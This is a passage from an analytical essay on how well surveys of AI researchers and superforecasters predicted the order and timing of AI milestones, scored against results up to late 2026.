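2. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points.
3. It averaged everyone's curves, year by year.
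4. It reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

The mean forecast can reach 50% before most respondents' own forecasts do. If three people put the chance of success by 2030 at 95%, 40% and 30%, the mean is 55%, although two of them think success is unlikely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that combining such forecasts by median instead of mean changes the results a lot, though its author had very little confidence that the median was better.

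The procedure also explains why the 2016 paper's forecast for a bestselling novel is 2049. Among respondents who gave years, the median for a 50% chance was 30 years, which points to 2046, but the averaged curves of both halves of the respondents reach 50% after 33 years.

The two wordings often produce different forecasts, though they should produce the same ones. In 2016, the median respondent expected an even chance of a Top 40 song within 10 years, but people asked for the chance of such a song within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. In 2023, the forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years away under one wording and 34 under the other. Asking about every occupation instead of every task changes the forecast even more, from 2042 to 2098 in the 2024 round.

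This should affect the order of tasks less than it affects the dates, because every task went through the same procedure. The table shows the forecasts for nine tasks. The 2022 dates come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Scott Alexander scored the first two surveys. The last column ranks the tasks by their dates in the 2023 survey.

| Task | 2016: median years | 2016: years from averaged curves | 2022: median date | 2023: rank |
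|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 | 2027 | 4 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | 3 | 2024 | 3 |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2027 | 6 |
| Write a good school history essay | 7 | 9.6 | 2025 | 2 |
| Make a Top 40 song | 10 | 11.4 | 2029 | 5 |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 8.2 | 2025 | 1 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 30 | 33 | 2032 | 7 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 33.8 | 2027 | 8 |
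| Prove theorems for top journals | 50 | 43.4 | 2037 | 9 |

AI Impacts reports that by 2023 the forecast date for the novel had fallen to about 2030. VentureBeat gives forecasts of 22 years (2045) for proving theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years (2050) for solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

### A good score for the first survey

In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the 2016 forecasts. By its count, the researchers had expected machines to manage about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and machines had managed ten. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

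To test the order, Rethink Priorities reassigned the forecast dates to the tasks at random, and the score worsened to 0.31. But it tried only one shuffle, which scored worse than average. Under its method, which rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which amounts to expecting nine successes without saying which, would have scored 0.22. So the researchers had a good idea of how many tasks machines would master, but the score is weak evidence that they knew which ones.

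The rounding probably hid some of the researchers' knowledge, but comparing pairs of tasks avoids this problem. Matching each of the ten tasks that had happened with each of the 22 that hadn't gives 220 pairs. The researchers gave both tasks the same date in 58 of them. In the other 162, they expected the right task first 105 times and the wrong one 57 times, or 35%.

The author acknowledged that several verdicts were also matters of judgement. In response to readers' comments, the author stopped counting AlphaStar as beating the best StarCraft players and started counting ChatGPT as able to explain a program's moves in a game. Only the second change affected the score, raising it from 0.19 to 0.21, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores the same whether or not the event happens.

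The essay was harder to judge. Rethink Priorities counted it as a failure, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. The author later agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot passed, but didn't change the verdict because Bing came out after the cut-off. Counting the essay as a success would have worsened the score to about 0.24, even though the researchers had given it a 50% chance of happening within seven years, almost exactly how long it took.

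Another dispute was about Python, because the question assumes that the program has only a specification and some examples, whereas language models were trained on many copies of the standard solutions. One reader thought Angry Birds looked achievable and that nobody was trying. Another joked that a researcher who solved it at a serious company might be fired for wasting time.

### The second survey

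One commenter, who had independently found the 2016 forecasts well calibrated, thought the 2022 survey suggested that this was luck. Alexander argues the same. By his scoring, the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted six tasks too early and six too late. Those surveyed in 2022 predicted nine tasks too late and none too early, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range.

Some of the 2022 forecasts were already wrong when people made them. The median respondent did not expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although Pluribus had beaten professionals in 2019, perhaps because the question looked like a trick. ChatGPT also achieved five other tasks about three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts for them were four to ten years. The correlation between the expected order and the real one was only 0.1 to 0.2.

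Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable: about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and about 50 for a hard one. If so, they would give the same numbers in any year, and would look clever if they happened to answer at the right time. The data partly support this, since the median task's forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

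But the forecast dates for the hardest tasks moved closer, by 24 years for the Putnam competition, 29 for proving theorems publishable in top journals and 14 for writing a bestselling novel. The mathematics forecasts moved a long way in the right direction, but the correction was still far too small.

### The nine tasks at the end of 2026

A strict and a lenient reading of the evidence give a range for how well the order forecast in 2016 has held up. On the strict reading, a task counts as mastered only if a machine has publicly met its full wording, while on the lenient reading a close result is enough.

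The best evidence for the Putnam competition comes from a model called DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. The model had far more computing time than an exam allows, and the problems had been public for a year. But several systems have since achieved perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), so there is little reason to doubt the result.

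| Task | Threshold | Strict | Lenient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Good enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals; Alexander reports that all three judges accepted this |
| Angry Birds | Better than the best players on new levels | Not shown | Not shown | Alexander found no success by 2023 |
| Laundry | Quality and speed of the median shop employee | Not shown | 2026 | Popular Science: a robot folds towels only, at 68% of a worker's pace |
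| School essay | High grades | 2023 | 2023 | Alexander; Scarfe and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average student in university exams |
| Pop song | Good enough for the US Top 40 | Not shown | 2026 | A largely AI-made song topped Spotify's Swedish chart |
| Python code | Readable code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Novel | Good enough for the New York Times list | Not shown | Not shown | Boréal doesn't know how much AI contributed to the disputed French bestseller |
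| Putnam | Level with the best entrants | 2025 | 2025 | Shao and colleagues |
| Top theorems | Routine and autonomous, including the choice of theorem | Not shown | 2026 | Understanding AI: OpenAI released 706 results at once, but on problems that people had posed |

Nine tasks form 36 pairs. One pair has no forecast order, because the 2016 median forecasts were the same for the pop song and Python code. Other pairs have no observed order, because machines have achieved neither task yet or achieved both in the same year. The remaining pairs divide as follows.

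| Reading | Pairs with a result | Forecast order right | Forecast order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Lenient | 31 | 18 | 13 |
| Strict, without Angry Birds | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Lenient, without Angry Birds | 24 | 17 | 7 |

The researchers got 36% of the pairs wrong on the strict reading and 42% on the lenient one, somewhat better than the roughly 50% expected from random guesses. These nine tasks are a selection, but the strict figure is close to the 35% for all 32 tasks in 2023. Many of the pairs also share a task. The Putnam competition alone accounts for four reversals on either reading, because machines matched the best students before they had mastered Angry Birds, laundry, pop songs or novels.

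The forecasts look worse when the machines' achievements are judged leniently. By that standard, machines have proved theorems worthy of top journals, which the researchers had forecast for 20 years after a bestselling novel. They have also mastered laundry and pop songs by that standard, both before Angry Birds.

The verdict on Angry Birds is the least certain, because it dates from 2023 and hardly anyone works on the game. If a good lab could have mastered it years ago, it met the definition of feasible then, and the researchers may have been right about it. If Angry Birds is excluded, they got 29% of pairs wrong on both readings.

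The most striking reversal is between mathematics and the novel, but the researchers had not been very sure that the novel would come first. Their averaged curves put it only about ten months before the Putnam competition. The forecast gap between the novel and top-journal theorems was ten years, so that reversal is harder to excuse, but it counts only on the lenient reading. A bestseller also depends on a publisher and a marketing budget, so a machine could write a good enough novel without anyone finding out.

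The researchers surveyed in 2023 had seen ChatGPT, and they correctly moved Python code and the school essay to the front of the list. They did badly at ordering the six tasks that machines had not yet mastered. On the lenient reading, 11 pairs of those tasks now have a result, and the researchers had 8 of them in the wrong order. On the strict reading, they had 4 out of 5 wrong. All of these mistakes involve mathematics or Angry Birds, so they amount to only two surprises. Still, the researchers couldn't tell which task would come next, even after seeing the first successes of language models.

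### Superforecasters and panels

People with a record of good forecasting did no better on mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. Its 2025 follow-up reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had thought the result almost four times as likely, so in this case knowledge of the field helped more than general forecasting skill. A single event can't show that someone forecasts badly, though, since things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

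The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the round was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

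The panel's long-range dates depend on definitions as much as those of AI Impacts do. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, assuming this happened before 2100. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given 2042 for all tasks, including physical ones. The harder goal has the earlier date, which makes sense only if the respondents or the questions differed in ways that explain the gap.

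Epoch AI reviewed a more successful survey, in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast a year ahead. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were within 13 points on two other tests but expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where AI reached 82%. They ranked the four tests correctly by final score except for one reversed pair, but the ranking at the time of the forecast was equally accurate. They also expected three AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

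Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

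Planned Obsolescence checked ten predictions from January 2026, with help from two AI models. In each of five fields, the author had given AI an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. By August, mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, playing and designing games were a little ahead, and video and logistics were about on time. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems in mathematics but was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Even in mathematics, the harder prediction was ambiguous, because it required a publishable paper and several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write one.

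At least one forecast was too fast on measurable progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Its authors' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

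### Do errors of date and order go together?

A forecaster who gets the order wrong must also have at least one date wrong. But someone who expects everything to take twice as long as it does still gets the order right, despite missing every date. Similarly, if the timelines in *AI 2027* were all too short by the same factor, their order could still be perfect.

Forecasters put two tasks in the wrong order only when they misjudge them by different amounts. A rough measure of the error is the time a task took divided by the time forecast in 2016. This ratio is about 1 for poker and the school essay, about 0.5 for Python code, about 0.27 for the Putnam competition and, on the lenient reading, 0.2 for top-journal theorems. For laundry it is nearly 2, even if towels count. The researchers expected top-journal theorems to take nine times as long as laundry, but the two took about equally long.

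Large errors in both directions can cancel out. In the 2016 survey, Alexander counted six tasks forecast too early and six too late, which made the survey look unbiased, and Rethink Priorities found that moving all the dates earlier or later only made the score worse. Neither result shows that the researchers were too optimistic about robots and far too pessimistic about mathematics. In the 2022 survey, the dates were too late for almost every task and the order was close to random. It is hard to say whether a general bias makes the order worse, because there are only two surveys to compare and different tasks could be scored in each.

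The two recent errors are related, because mathematics is the main cause of both. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, according to Todd, slightly later than the previous year's forecast. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one such problem, Navier–Stokes, and in November, less than two years after the survey, Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He got the date wrong because he underestimated how much AI's rapid progress at the first would carry over to the second.
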